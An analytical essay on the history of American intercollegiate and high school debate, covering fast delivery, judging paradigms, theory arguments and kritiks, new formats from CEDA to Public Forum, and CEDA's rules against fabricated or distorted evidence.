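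A judge who listens mainly for summary lines learns what a card supposedly proves before anyone has checked whether it does, and with dozens of cards in a speech, opponents can check only a few. Eckstein argues that debaters have no time to assess the credibility of each source, so they rank evidence by how much it could help or hurt their chances of winning. He warns of a "race to the margins," in which a team looks for an obscure argument to defeat a more probable one.

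He gives an example from the 2012 final, where the resolution concerned American support for democracy in the Middle East. The negative argued that President Obama needed to save his political capital for legislation on Jackson-Vanik, a Cold War law restricting trade with Russia. It claimed that without that legislation, the United States and Russia would fight a nuclear war that would end in human extinction. If the affirmative failed to answer this unlikely chain of events, it would probably lose the debate. But the affirmative could reply that Obama had no political capital left to save, and if the negative dropped that short reply, its whole argument would fail.

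### The case for speed

Robert Rowland won the 1976 National Debate Tournament with Frank Cross and later became a professor at the University of Kansas. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *In debate, it's good to have a lot to say* (2006), he answers critics of fast speech by saying that a team needs strong positions and a lot of evidence to beat Harvard or Dartmouth, and time is limited. He compares debaters to doctors in an emergency, who don't explain their orders in long paragraphs, and adds that debaters speak normally when fast talking wouldn't work.

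The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks. A doctor wants to be understood, and a nurse who misses an instruction can ask the doctor to repeat it, but a debater may gain if the other team misses something. Cross-examination, which the National Debate Tournament adopted in 1976, helps a little because an opponent can ask about an argument that went by too quickly, but three minutes of questions won't cover nine minutes of fast speech.

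Rowland's main point is stronger. A debater speaking at 300 words a minute has 2,400 words in an eight-minute speech, twice as many as at 150, and could use them to explain the same arguments in twice the depth. Whether debaters do so depends on how judges decide rounds. If judges treat every unanswered claim as conceded, twelve thin arguments may be more effective than six thorough ones, but if they compare the quality of arguments, the extra words are better spent on support.

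The history of the finals gives some support to both sides. Southworth recalls that in 1948 three prominent coaches listed the worst faults of debaters. E. R. Nichols put insufficient research first, Martin Holcomb chose repeated assertions without proof, and Glenn Capp chose sweeping conclusions from too little evidence. The finalists of 1984 used 192 quotations, so Holcomb's complaint would not apply to them. Southworth thinks the three coaches would admire the research and be less happy with the speaking. Capp might still object to sweeping conclusions if he heard a speaker argue in nine minutes that a Middle East policy would lead to human extinction.

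Much of this disagreement is about clarity as much as speed. The Georgia State director advised students facing a faster team to speak more slowly than their opponents, give their four best answers and leave out the other eleven. If an argument was incomprehensible, he suggested that the debater tell the judge, "I refuse to answer this argument," and invite the judge to vote against the team if he or she was willing to reward a speech that nobody could understand. He had recommended this for years but had never seen a student brave enough to try it.

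## Judging philosophies and arguments about the rules, 1970s to 1990s

In the 1970s, coaches began to write theories of how a judge should decide a debate. They called these theories paradigms, a word that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn had made fashionable in the 1960s. By the early 1980s, coaches were arguing about paradigms in print, and the winter 1982 issue of the *Journal of the American Forensic Association* had five essays on how to tell a good one from a bad one.

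Until then most judges had shared one approach. Zarefsky recalls that it got its present name, "stock issues", when it became one option among several.

### Jurors and legislators

A stock issues judge asks whether there is a significant harm, whether it would continue without the plan, whether the plan would solve it, and whether the plan falls within the resolution. The affirmative must establish all four points, and the negative wins by defeating any one. Corbit (2017), in *A Theory-Centered Model of Debate Assessment*, compares the affirmative to a prosecutor, the judge to a juror, and the present system to a defendant who gets the benefit of the doubt.

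A plan can pass all of these tests and still be a bad idea, because none of them measures the harm it would do. The policymaker paradigm addresses this by having the judge pretend to be an official with the power to adopt the plan and compare the world with it to the world without it. Woods explains in *Changing the Game* that the negative could now admit that a problem existed and that the plan would solve it, and still win by showing that the side effects would be worse. The negative could also propose an alternative, which made counterplans much more useful.

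This is closer to how governments are supposed to choose. But a judge who multiplies the size of a harm by its probability has to take a tiny chance of human extinction seriously, so debaters had good reason to end their arguments with nuclear war, as the negative did in the 2012 final.

### Testing whether the resolution is true

David Zarefsky, who had been the top speaker at the National Debate Tournament as a student, coached Northwestern University to the championship in 1974. He wanted debate to be a way of finding things out, and in papers from 1972 onward he proposed that the judge treat the resolution as a scientist treats a hypothesis and doubt it until there is enough evidence to accept it.

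A judge acting as a policymaker asks whether the plan would do more good than harm, while a judge acting as a hypothesis tester asks whether the resolution is true and treats the plan only as an example supporting it. The negative tries to refute the resolution by showing, for instance, that the problem has other causes or that something else would solve it just as well. The judge can conclude that the resolution is probably true, that it is false, or that the evidence is too mixed to decide. Goodnight and Mitchell quote Zarefsky's view that a rigorous enough debate could give its conclusion "the same status of knowledge" as a scientific result.

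This paradigm was more directly concerned with truth than any of the others. It also had a weakness that O'Neill had identified in the juryman's vote half a century earlier, which is that a judge who starts in doubt will often still be in doubt at the end. A critic pointed out in 1984 that the more carefully a judge avoids accepting false claims, the more true ones the judge will reject, and asked why accepting a false claim should always be the worse mistake.

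However, debaters damaged hypothesis testing mainly by how they used it. A scientist can test a hypothesis against rival explanations that contradict one another, because testing an explanation does not require believing it. Negative teams claimed the same freedom. In the invented nuclear round, they could argue that the government should build wind farms instead, that it should build nothing and let higher prices reduce demand, and that any fall in coal use would ruin the mining states. The last argument counts against the first two, since both proposals would also reduce coal use.

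Offering several rival explanations would do no harm in a laboratory, because each can be tested for as long as it needs. In a debate, the affirmative has to use speaking time to answer each one, and the negative can keep whichever gets the weakest answer and abandon the others. The rule therefore made spreading easier, although it was meant to make testing more thorough.

Goodnight and Mitchell write that people came to identify the paradigm with contradictory arguments and spreading, and forgot the reasons for it. Thomas Hollihan had argued in 1983 that nobody could separate the value of a paradigm from the way debaters used it. The critic who raised the problem of doubt also suggested, as a remedy, that the negative decide before the round which of its options was closest to the truth. That would have removed the contradictions, but a team that did it alone would have given up arguments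 its rivals were still using.

Goodnight and Mitchell think the paradigm failed partly because coaches treated it only as a way to decide contests, while Zarefsky had hoped that debate would add to knowledge outside the contests. Goodnight and Mitchell proposed a public archive of debates in which a reporter covering arms control, for example, could look up the sources that winning teams cited most often. Such a list would show which sources had been useful for winning, but those sources would be reliable only if judges had rewarded reliability.

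### The blank slate, the game and the critic

Walter Ulrich defended the tabula rasa ("blank slate") paradigm, in which judges set aside their personal beliefs about both the topic and how to decide a debate. They judge by whatever standard the debaters establish, such as that of a policymaker. The appeal is fairness, since any fixed standard suits some teams better than others. According to Corbit, many college judges now work this way.

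Woods doubts that any judge can be a completely blank slate, because debaters never state every assumption a debate rests on. When neither team said how to decide, judges usually defaulted to policymaking and compared costs and benefits.

Alfred Snider published an essay in 1984 that treated debate as a game. He saw policymaking and hypothesis testing as decision rules, or ways of keeping score within the game, rather than as paradigms. In a retrospective essay in McGee's *Twenty Years of Gaming* (2003), he claims that most American teams and judges had adopted his view, often without knowing it. He thinks debaters never argued about it in rounds because it favored neither side. His claim about adoption is hard to check, since he counts people who had never heard of the theory, but it fits what Alford found about how college debaters had come to see their activity.

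Another group wanted the judge to evaluate arguments, not just record them. V. William Balthrop described the judge as a "critic of argument" in 1983. The next year Robert Rowland, the 1976 champion who later defended fast speech, proposed that a debate judge should simply be a debate judge, with no imaginary role. Ulrich answered that this was a tautology. *Adaptation To Adjudication Styles In Debates And Debate Education* (2010) takes his side, explaining that a judge whose job is to apply the rules still needs someone to say what the rules are.

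Corbit's complaint about the critic is that judges get too much room to intervene. O'Neill had wanted them to have it.

### One dropped claim before six judges

The table applies each paradigm to the false carbon claim in the invented nuclear round. The negative made the claim without evidence, and the affirmative answered it one speech too late.

| Judge | Imaginary role | What the judge asks | Effect of the carbon claim | Likely winner |
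|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock issues | Juror | Did the affirmative prove every required point? | The plan no longer solves the harm | Negative |
| Policymaker | Legislator or official | Does the plan do more good than harm? | The plan's only benefit becomes a cost | Negative, if the judge relies on the flow |
| Hypothesis tester | Scientist | Is the resolution probably true? | A claim without data refutes nothing, unless silence counts as agreement | Affirmative in principle, negative if the judge relies on the flow |
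| Tabula rasa | None | Whatever the debaters establish | Conceded, so true | Negative, unless the affirmative wins a different standard |
| Game | Referee | Who did better under the rules? | The affirmative missed its turn to reply | Negative |
| Critic of argument | Critic | Which side argued better? | A bare assertion, worth little even unanswered | Probably affirmative |

Three of these roles would lead a judge to the right answer if the judge played them fully. A real official would ask an adviser how much carbon a reactor emits, a scientist would not accept a measurement because a colleague forgot to object, and a real critic would notice that the claim had no support. But judges who acted as officials or scientists generally still took the facts from the flow and used the role only to decide what to do with them.

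The paradigms therefore disagree less about a dropped false claim than their names suggest. Most of them change the question the judge answers at the end of the debate, but leave in place the rule that the judge must accept dropped arguments as true. Only the critic's role is to assess whether an argument was good.

The blank-slate judge is the least predictable, because the affirmative could still try to change the standard. Its first rebuttal speaker might take ten seconds to say, "Ignore factual claims that came without evidence, even if we missed them, because rewarding them teaches people to make things up." If the negative never replies, the judge has to adopt that rule and vote affirmative, so the false claim loses only because the negative dropped an argument too.

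### Asking judges what they believed

J. Robert Cox studied the judging philosophies of participants in the National Debate Tournament in 1974, and John Cross and Ronald Matlon published a similar analysis in 1978. Corbit, citing Cox's study, reports that judges at first used their written decisions to criticize the fast, jargon-heavy style. Later judges accepted the same tactics as normal and coached their own students to use them.

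Another survey asked judges about methods of refutation. *Standards For Judging Refutation in Intercollegiate Debate* repeated a questionnaire from 1960, with 29 questions about strategy, to see whether opinions had changed by 1972 or differed by region. Of the 850 judges who received it, 355 (42 percent) replied, and those who cared most about the subject may have been the most likely to answer.

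In 1984 James Hallmark mailed seven questions to coaches in the middle of the country, partly to show how inconsistent they were as judges. He wanted judges to agree on standards such as how much evidence a team needs. Agreement would have let debaters prepare for one standard. The paradigms gave judges words to explain their differences but did not reduce them.

### Arguments about the rules

If a judge has no fixed standard for deciding a debate, the teams can also compete over which standard to use. Debaters call arguments about how a debate should be conducted or judged "theory arguments." A team making one usually proposes a rule, claims that the other team broke it, gives reasons for the rule, such as fairness or education, and asks the judge to vote against the other team.

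Topicality is the oldest example. It stops an affirmative team from surprising its opponents with a plan that has nothing to do with the resolution, but it is also a quick way to use up an opponent's time. In the nuclear round, the negative could say that loan guarantees are a form of banking and therefore do not "expand nuclear power". The argument is weak, but the affirmative may lose the whole debate if it fails to answer it. If the affirmative answers well, the negative drops the argument and loses only the seconds it took to make it.

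Those seconds matter more to the affirmative. Suppose the negative spends thirty seconds on topicality during its two middle speeches, and the first affirmative rebuttal needs thirty seconds to reply. That is about 4 percent of the negative's thirteen minutes but 10 percent of the affirmative's five. Affirmative teams responded with another theory argument, the reverse voting issue, which asks the judge to vote against a team for raising a bad topicality complaint. The negative must then answer that, so both teams are arguing about the rules instead of reactors.

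Debaters also argued about conditional positions, which are proposals that a team can abandon without penalty. The negative might offer the wind farms, see how the affirmative responds, and then go back to defending the present system. Affirmative teams complained that they could not build a case against opponents who kept changing position. Negative teams replied that the affirmative chooses the plan, prepares it for months, and speaks first and last, so the negative needs some flexibility. Woods thinks most people found that reply persuasive and let debaters argue about contradictions in the rounds where they came up.

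Both sides had a reasonable point, and a tournament could have settled the dispute with a rule. Most did not, so teams argued about it in round after round, and the result depended on which team handled the argument better that day. A team could lose a debate about energy policy because it had failed to answer one sentence about conditionality.

A critic writing in 1986 blamed this on the growing popularity of tabula rasa combined with the growing use of theory arguments. The critic argued that judges who depend on debaters for their standards become "impotent as critics." This dependence grows because each theory argument that wins gives other teams a reason to prepare more of them.

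Some judges welcome theory arguments. The director of debate at Concordia University Irvine writes in *Judge Philosophies* that "theory comes first in debate". It makes sense to settle the rules before deciding who won under them, but this order also lets a dropped theory argument decide a debate before the judge considers anything else, which makes theory one of the most efficient arguments a team can make.

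*Talking* (2006), a conference paper on argumentation, defends the practice more broadly. It describes at least two competing sets of norms in American college debate and claims that people can argue about norms without losing the ability to settle disputes. That is plausible when someone outside the dispute can enforce the outcome, but in a debate round the judge who settles the dispute may have promised to have no view about the norms.

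### The kritik

From the early 1990s, debaters took the argument about standards further with the kritik, the German word for critique. A kritik challenges the assumptions or language of the other team's case and asks the judge to decide on that basis instead of comparing the effects of the plan.

Until then both teams had accepted a convention called fiat, the pretense that the plan would take effect if the judge voted for it. Teams using kritiks pointed out that the judge's vote does not enact the plan. They argued that the judge should instead evaluate how the debaters spoke, because that speech really happens in the room. Some teams asked judges to vote against racist or sexist language. Others offered poetry, music or personal stories and asked the judge to compare their performance with the opponents' more conventional speeches.

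In the nuclear round, a negative team might argue that the affirmative treats global warming as a technical problem for engineers and ignores the people who live beside uranium mines. The negative would ask the judge to reject this way of thinking. The affirmative could still correctly reply that reactors burn nothing, but this would no longer matter because the judge would not be deciding the round on emissions.

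Woods compares the earlier shift from stock issues to policymaking with switching from checkers to chess, in which the pieces gained new powers but everyone knew what each could do. He compares the arrival of the kritik with switching from chess to Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game in which what a character can do depends much more on the player. A kritik can also remove an opponent's pieces by making a carefully researched advantage irrelevant.

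A kritik can change the question without being mere technique, because its criticism may be correct. A government that ignored people living near mines, for example, would be making a real mistake. The trouble comes when a team counts every reply as further proof. In Woods's example, a team criticizes its opponents for describing foreign countries as threats. The opponents answer that ignoring a threat makes war more likely. The first team replies that this is exactly the kind of thinking it was criticizing, a response that works equally well whether the threat is imaginary or real.

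When debate is treated as a game, a judge can vote for a position without believing it. Some kritik teams instead wanted the ballot to be a personal pledge, which Woods thinks turns debate into "ideological evangelism" and prevents students from trying out ideas. Some debaters refused to ask for a win. Tournaments responded by warning that if a judge did not name one winner and one loser, the staff would choose a result, usually at random.

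Snider was more relaxed. In McGee's collection, he describes discourse, performance and political projects as new decision rules, each introduced to replace an old one, and he sees the variety as a sign of health. He adds that a team presenting a "project" is almost always still trying to win. He also describes a round between Kansas and Vermont that followed the usual policy lines until Vermont asked for a decision based on the discourse and framework that Kansas had advocated.

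Woods explains that judges are former debaters and tend to accept what they did as students, but a new style can begin only if judges trained in the old one vote for it. Debaters would not have kept using the kritik, or counterplans before it, if those arguments had never won rounds. Judges were therefore choosing the style of debate, even those who believed they were leaving that choice to the debaters.

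### The case for tech over truth

Tech over truth has serious defenders. Their argument depends on three premises about judges and debaters.

The argument against judges intervening is that students do not choose their side, so a judge who votes on personal belief gives the win to whichever team was assigned the side the judge agrees with. This happened in early contest debate, when some judges felt it was their patriotic duty to vote against the British system. A coach writing for DebateDrills, a debate coaching company, replies that judges already intervene, because they decide which arguments are convincing in every round. This is true, but it doesn't show that more intervention would be harmless.

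A better objection is that the premise treats opinions and knowledge alike. In the nuclear round, the engineer's support for nuclear power is an opinion, and letting it affect the decision could be unfair to the negative. The engineer also knows that reactors do not burn coal, which any competent person could check, whichever team they favored. Excluding both protects the negative from prejudice, but it also lets the negative make false claims without consequence.

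The defenders also argue that intervention is unpredictable, since debaters can't prepare for everything a judge might know. Organizers of the All Japan High School English Debate Tournament took this problem seriously because most of their debaters have only a year or two of experience. According to *Adaptation To Adjudication Styles In Debates And Debate Education*, they limited each side to two issues and told judges not to dismiss arguments on moral grounds. If a team says something offensive and its opponents don't reply, the judge basically has to accept the argument as presented.

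The rule was easy to follow, but it gave competitors little reason to avoid offensive remarks, since judges could not penalize them. In a debate about lowering the age of adulthood to eighteen, a negative team argued against letting young people marry without their parents' approval, claiming that pregnant girls would pressure their boyfriends into marriage and ruin the lives of "boys with bright future".

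*Nobody Knows the Trouble I See*, a Victory Briefs essay on Lincoln-Douglas debate (an American one-against-one format), describes the harm to students who have to listen. It claims that many women and students of color leave debate because of the hostility they face, and gives the example of a judge who told a young woman that moral theories permitting rape are acceptable.

Judges can refuse some arguments without being unpredictable. The DebateDrills coach observes that nobody argues that racism is good, because everyone knows no judge would vote for it. Debaters can plan around a ban that all judges apply, but not one that depends on what a particular judge studied in college. Unpredictability is therefore a good argument against judges using private expertise, but a weak one against excluding claims that nearly everyone knows are false.

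The third premise is that opponents can answer bad arguments themselves. An absurd claim should take seconds to refute, and a team that cannot refute it deserves to lose. This is the most appealing part of the case because it gives students a reason to listen carefully and think quickly. But the affirmative rarely has time to answer everything, so even easy answers take time away from harder ones.

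The DebateDrills coach adds that good debaters rarely lose to terrible arguments, so the people who lose to them are mostly beginners. Answering a bad argument in one round does little to stop teams from using it in the next, but judges can stop them by refusing to vote for it.

### Where judges draw the line

The same coach also rejects the opposite extreme, judges who vote for positions they already agree with and fill in reasons the debaters never gave. The coach argues that students learn nothing from this, and that judges should use their expert knowledge to advise students afterwards instead of completing their arguments for them.

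The coach proposes testing whether the debater gave a warrant, meaning a reason why the claim leads to the conclusion. Many theory arguments fail this test. In Lincoln-Douglas debate, for instance, an affirmative speaker may claim the right to choose the moral standard for the round because the negative has a seven-minute speech and the affirmative has only four minutes to answer it. The imbalance is real, but it could justify almost any favor to the affirmative, so the speaker still has to explain why it justifies this one. A judge who applies the test ignores the claim even if the negative never answers it.

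A debater can meet the requirement by inventing a reason. The coach gives the example of a team that insists "USFG" in its opponents' plan stands for the United States Facetors Guild, which has no nuclear weapons to give up, instead of the United States federal government. The coach trusts judges to recognize blatantly false claims like this one, and accepts that they may also reject a few doubtful but true arguments.

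In the nuclear round, the test would exclude the carbon claim as first made, because the negative gave no reason for it. But the negative could add that mining and enriching uranium uses a great deal of fossil fuel. Mining and enrichment do cause emissions, although only a small fraction of what a coal plant releases for the same electricity. The claim would then have a warrant and no longer be absurd on its face, but it would still be false. The engineer would know that. A judge without the engineer's training might not, and would probably accept the claim if the affirmative didn't answer it. The requirement does at least make false claims take longer to present, so the negative has time for fewer of them.

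## New formats and rules meant to change how debaters win, 1971 to today

Since 1971, American coaches and debate organizations that disliked fast, technical debate have repeatedly started contests with different rules, so they did not have to win over its judges. Most wanted debates an ordinary listener could follow. Few were mainly concerned with whether the winning arguments were true, and organizers have usually dealt with accuracy through separate rules about evidence.

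| Format | Founding complaint | What the founders changed | Speed and jargon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross Examination Debate Association (college, 1971) | Fast speech and jargon on the National Debate Tournament circuit | Slower style, with a balance of analysis, evidence and delivery | Both had grown by the early 1990s, and much of the older circuit had joined by 1995 |
| Lincoln-Douglas (high school, about 1980) | Policy debate's speed and piles of evidence | One debater on each side, topics about values, natural delivery | Fast speakers were winning by 2000 |
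| National Educational Debate Association (college, 1994) | The Cross Examination Debate Association had become too technical | Slower style for a general audience | Unclear |
| International Public Debate Association (college, 1997) | Too much speed, evidence and jargon in both older college circuits | Lay judges, a new topic every round, no printed evidence | Coaches disagree; some report more of both as outside teams joined |
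| Public Forum (high school, 2002) | Policy debate was shrinking and the public could not follow it | Short speeches, topics from the news, ordinary citizens as judges, no formal plans | Some technical language |
| Big Questions (high school, late 2010s) | Few chances to debate science, philosophy and religion | Topics on those subjects, open to lay judges | Unclear |

There is too little on record about the National Educational Debate Association and Big Questions to count them for or against any pattern, but there is more about the other four.

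### How a protest group came to resemble its rival

The Cross Examination Debate Association (CEDA) began as a southwestern group in September 1971 and took its present name in May 1974, according to its constitution (2022). Its founder, Jack Howe, led a small group of teams away from the National Debate Tournament. Perez (2023) writes in *International Public Debate at a Critical Pedagogical Juncture* that they objected to rapid-fire arguments full of ambiguous jargon.

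By the 1980s CEDA had outgrown the older National Debate Tournament circuit. Alan Cirlin, a debate coach in Texas, thought this success ruined CEDA. As teams left the older circuit, its smaller tournaments closed. Programs that still preferred the old style could not afford to travel to enough of the remaining tournaments, so they joined CEDA to fill their season. They brought their judges, their debaters and their ideas about how to debate. By 1995 much of the older community had joined CEDA.

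Cirlin had helped found a rival association by the time he gave this account, so he had a reason to blame newcomers. Allan Louden, a historian of college debate whom Perez also cites, holds CEDA's own members partly responsible. In the late 1980s and 1990s, many of its strongest teams were content to compete mainly against teams like themselves, and they traveled almost as much as teams on the older circuit.

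In 1991 K. R. Colbert compared speaking rates in the two associations, and two years later D. A. Frank wrote about CEDA's changing delivery. Corbit later studied CEDA's 2014 championship final, between Oklahoma and Towson, and concluded that the judges' feedback reinforced speed, spreading and jargon. One final cannot represent a whole association, and Corbit was arguing for a new judging method. Still, Howe's teams had left the other circuit to avoid this sort of debate.

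CEDA's stated goals hardly changed in the meantime. More than 25 years after CEDA was founded, Simerly wrote in *"Speak a new world!" The Cross Examination Debate Association* that it had always stressed a balance between analysis, evidence and delivery. By then, coaches who wanted that balance had already left to form other groups.

### Checking the dates

Corbit claims more broadly that debate groups, including the National Debate Tournament and CEDA, formed in protest against technical tactics and that each adopted those tactics "not long after formation."

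The National Debate Tournament could hardly have been founded as a protest against technical debate. It began in 1947, and Corbit dates the first widespread recognition of that style to the late 1950s. CEDA did begin as a protest and did adopt the technical tactics, but this took fifteen to twenty years, long enough for several generations of students to learn, compete and graduate in the slower style.

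Key, another debate scholar, proposed in 2014 that a debate organization's style lasts about twenty years. Perez quotes the dates behind this estimate. Serious criticism of the National Debate Tournament began in 1968, 21 years after its founding. CEDA, which Key dates from 1973, had effectively merged with the National Debate Tournament by the early 1990s. Critics condemned the National Parliamentary Debate Association only thirteen years after its founding in 1993.

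The estimate is too neat, because Key counts up to criticism in one case, a merger in another and a condemnation in the last. Criticism is a poor sign of change, since someone complained about debaters' delivery as early as 1918. The dates do support the weaker conclusion that a founder's preferences about style can last a decade or more but seldom outlast the founder's influence over who joins and who judges.

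### Lincoln-Douglas debate speeds up

The National Speech & Debate Association, then called the National Forensic League, introduced Lincoln-Douglas debate to give high school students an alternative to policy debate. The topics are questions of values, such as whether a just society should use the death penalty. Each debater names a value, such as justice, and a standard for measuring it, then argues that their side meets the standard better.

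In *Speed in L/D*, written around 2000, the Maryland high school coach McCrady recalls that supporters of Lincoln-Douglas debate at first discouraged speed and encouraged a natural delivery. The year he wrote it, he watched a Virginia debater win at a district tournament with a case he estimated at over 200 words a minute. Her opponent spoke at a normal pace, a little over half as fast, and tried hard to answer everything. If a normal pace is 120 to 150 words a minute, the winner probably spoke at between 220 and 270, faster than the college finalists of 1949 but slower than those of 1990.

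McCrady had served on a jury in 1995, and he compared her with the prosecutor, who spoke slowly from a legal pad and made sure no juror missed a point. He thought fast speech was useful only in competitive debate and high-pressure sales, so he believed coaches who taught it were doing their students a disservice.

He saw that students had the usual competitive reasons to speak fast anyway, and that judges did little to stop them. Some judges could follow fast speech and expected a fast reply. Others could not follow it but refused to mark it down, and even gave the speaker credit for putting the opponent at a disadvantage. Only a third group of judges penalized it.

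The judges who rewarded speeches they could not follow matter most here. A custom of natural delivery depends on judges to enforce it, and these judges apparently thought it would be unfair or old-fashioned to penalize speed. The founders had also left in place the incentive to speak quickly, because the affirmative still has to answer a longer speech than its own.

Because the format is about values, debaters also found ways to win with moral philosophy. On the national circuit, the tournaments that draw the strongest teams in the country, some debaters challenge opponents to prove basic moral claims. Victory Briefs describes students objecting that they should not have to prove that rape or genocide is bad. A debater who prepared a case about prisons may have no answer ready to the theory that nothing is morally wrong.

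Other debaters use short arguments, called tricks, that would decide the round if the opponent missed them. An affirmative might slip in a sentence asking the judge to decide the debate on the first speech alone, when only the affirmative has spoken. If the negative fails to answer it, a judge who follows the flow strictly would have to vote for the affirmative. Many judges now say in advance that they will not vote for tricks.

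### International Public Debate and its lay judges

In 1997, Cirlin summed up what had gone wrong with policy debate as "Too much speed. Too much evidence. Too much jargon." He and another coach, Jack Rogers, had spent a week in May 1996 designing an alternative. With Trey Gibson, they founded what became the International Public Debate Association and wrote rules against each of those faults.

Tournament staff give the two debaters a sheet of five topics. The debaters take turns crossing one out, starting with the negative, until one remains. They then have thirty minutes to prepare for a 26-minute debate. Since the topic changes every round, nobody can spend a year building files on it. Debaters may not bring printed evidence into the round, and under the original rules they could not copy quotations word for word into their notes. The association also asks tournaments to use lay judges,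 including undergraduates and the competitors' friends and relatives.

For years the association was small and mostly southeastern. Then two national speech societies, Pi Kappa Delta and Phi Rho Pi, added the format to their championships in 2014 and 2015, and an East Coast league tried it in 2018. Tournaments moved online during the pandemic, which let distant teams meet more often. At a 2021 panel called "Taking Back IPDA," coaches complained about fast talking, jargon and a competitor who kept interrupting an opponent with points of order, a custom from parliamentary debate.

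Perez interviewed fourteen students, former competitors, coaches and administrators about the format. Two thought it was getting worse, five spoke well of it, and most of the others were unsure. One former competitor complained of opponents who disputed the meaning of "vulnerable", argued from "grammatology" (a term from French philosophy), or cited some absurd rule and claimed to have won by it. A coach who had been involved since the beginning said that techniques from CEDA and parliamentary debate were creeping into new programs.

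These interviews show what participants were worried about, but not how much debating changed. Perez found many of the participants through personal contacts and did not measure anyone's speaking rate. Their stories are mostly about jargon, odd interpretations and manners, and less about speed. Online tournaments also brought regions together, which may have made existing differences more visible.

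### What caused the drift

Perez's sources mostly blame people moving between formats. This explanation fits CEDA best, because newcomers arrived in large numbers and brought their own judges. It also fits International Public Debate, where complaints became more urgent after outside programs joined. Lincoln-Douglas is harder to explain this way because McCrady doesn't mention newcomers. But policy debate had used fast speech for decades, and students and coaches could pick it up without changing schools.

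Corbit puts more weight on judges, whom most associations choose from among coaches and former debaters. Judging can explain why a technique survives once it is in a format, but it explains less well how the technique got into a format whose first judges disliked it, unless the judges changed too. CEDA's judges did change, because the programs that joined late supplied judges as well as debaters.

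Prizes alone probably matter less. CEDA ranks programs on their success over a whole season, which gives them a reason to attend more tournaments. But Simerly points out that the ranking counts wins by beginners as much as wins by experienced students, so it does not especially reward the most technical teams. Even without a trophy, debaters want to win the round, and they will do what the judge accepts.

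Differences between regions are the best evidence that unwritten norms matter. The International Public Debate Association has one constitution, but Perez's interviewees describe different styles in the Southeast, Northeast and Northwest. A southeastern coach said that most judges there were still lay people, especially in person. The coach who worried about creeping techniques thought new programs elsewhere lacked mentors. Both had been involved with the format for over 25 years and may have favored their own region. Local tournaments also apply the rules differently, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

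The causes seem to act at different stages. Debaters borrow or invent a technique, then keep it or drop it depending on how judges respond. A written statement of ideals affects how judges respond only if someone recruits judges who agree with it and trains the people who run the next tournament.

### What held, and what debaters exploited instead

Rules that anyone can check lasted better than rules about style. A tournament director can see whether a debater has brought a box of printed evidence or whether the topic has changed, but judges find it harder to agree on when speech is too fast or vocabulary too technical. The complaints Perez records are about things the rules leave to judgment, and none is about printed files returning to International Public Debate.

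Because the topic changes every round, tournament staff have to write many topics quickly, and some are lopsided or silly. The former competitor who objected to "grammatology" also complained about "Sanctions are better than negotiating", which he thought favored the affirmative, and "Michael Bloomberg will be the DNC 2020 candidate", a prediction nobody could settle in a half hour of preparation. A coach remembered a national final on whether Winnie the Pooh and Piglet would always be friends. On such topics, a debater can gain more from an unusual definition than from knowing the subject.

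Lay judging seems to limit jargon at tournaments that actually use lay judges, because parents can't vote for a term they don't understand. It limits speed less reliably. One student said lay judges had voted for opponents who spoke faster and presented more evidence. He was describing rounds he had lost, but McCrady saw something similar among judges who could not keep up. Listeners may take fast, confident speech as a sign of competence.

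Many debaters dislike lay judges. Three of the students and former competitors in Perez's study preferred experts, who gave them more useful advice after the round, and one saw no value in lay judging. Even a veteran who had watched the association grow from the start wanted a mixture of lay and expert judges, because students learn more by adapting to whoever is judging. Debaters' preference puts steady pressure on tournaments to bring experts back.

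Lay judges also know less about the subject, so a false statement may sound as good to them as a true one. The student who lost to faster speakers complained that his judges did not follow the news. The founders' changes made debates easier to follow, but the ban on printed evidence also made factual claims harder to check, because a debater can paraphrase a source from memory and the judge has no text to compare it with.

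An early critic of Public Forum called its restrictions artificial, arguing that people who debate policy always have some plan in mind. The critic also thought the lack of clear standards led coaches and students to play safe with set speeches instead of answering each other. Specialist vocabulary persisted too, according to a coach in Perez's study, who named Public Forum among the formats where it is common.

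CEDA has returned to lay judging as a partial remedy. Its by-laws promote Public Sphere Debate, a division in which debaters still use evidence and directors should recruit as many "nontraditional judges" as they can. Directors don't have to offer the division, so those who want the usual judges can leave it out.

### Rules against false evidence

Evidence rules address accuracy more directly than any of these formats do. CEDA's evidence policy is binding only at its national tournament, but the association encourages other tournaments to adopt most of it.

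Debaters fabricate evidence when they attribute a fact or opinion to a source that does not exist or does not contain it. They distort evidence when they misrepresent what a real source says or implies, for example by quoting it out of context or by adding or removing words in a way that substantially changes the meaning. Adding or removing words without marking the change also counts as distortion, even if the meaning stays the same.

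In the invented nuclear round, suppose a scientist had written, "If miners ran out of rich uranium ore and refiners used coal power to process poor ore, a reactor's total emissions could approach those of a coal plant." The negative reads only "a reactor's total emissions could approach those of a coal plant." Every word is real and in the right order, but the debater has turned a remote possibility into a general warning. CEDA would treat this as distortion, because the quotation now differs from the author's position in probability and force. Printing the omitted words in small type would not help, since a marked omission is acceptable only if it doesn't distort the author's meaning.

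Suppose a campaign pamphlet states that reactors emit more carbon than coal plants. A debater who quotes it accurately and names the source has broken no rule. Under CEDA's policy, as under the high school rules, it is up to the opponents to attack the pamphlet. CEDA also tells judges to decide on the arguments presented instead of their personal knowledge, though it adds that they need not be blank slates.

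### How a challenge works

A debater who suspects misuse should first discuss it privately with the other team. If that fails, the challenger needs documentation, such as a copy of the original source, and both sides may explain themselves to the judge. The association advises that the rest of the round focus only on the challenge. The team that turns out to be wrong loses the debate, as it would under the National Speech & Debate Association's rules, but here it also receives zero speaker points.

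This discourages reckless accusations, but it also affects which honest ones debaters make. Let p be the chance that the judge upholds the challenge and q the chance that the team would win the debate without it. Ignoring speaker points, a team that only wants to win should challenge when

p > q

A team with a 70 percent chance of winning the round gains from challenging a quotation only if it is more than 70 percent sure the challenge will succeed. A team with a 10 percent chance gains from challenging even on weak grounds. Debaters who are winning despite a distorted quotation therefore have little reason to expose it, and their opponents can use it again in the next round.

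CEDA allows two kinds of challenge after a round. During the tournament, someone can take a substantiated complaint to the director, and the judge may reverse the result, although the tournament won't repeat rounds that have already begun. After the national tournament, a debater, coach, judge or audience member from a member school who was in the room can write to the association's president with proof that the team used the evidence and that it was false. The executive council can reverse the recorded result, publish a censure or notify the college. These options remove some of the pressure to risk a round, but someone still has to notice the problem, and one altered phrase is easy to miss among so many quotations. Southworth found that after debaters first read more than 100 quotations in a National Debate Tournament final, no later final had fewer than 100.

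### Shared files and text from AI systems

Under CEDA's definitions of fabrication and distortion, a debater can be guilty of using a quotation that someone else altered. One researcher's file can supply many teams, so a careless omission could reach debaters who have never seen the original article, and each of them is responsible for checking the quotation.

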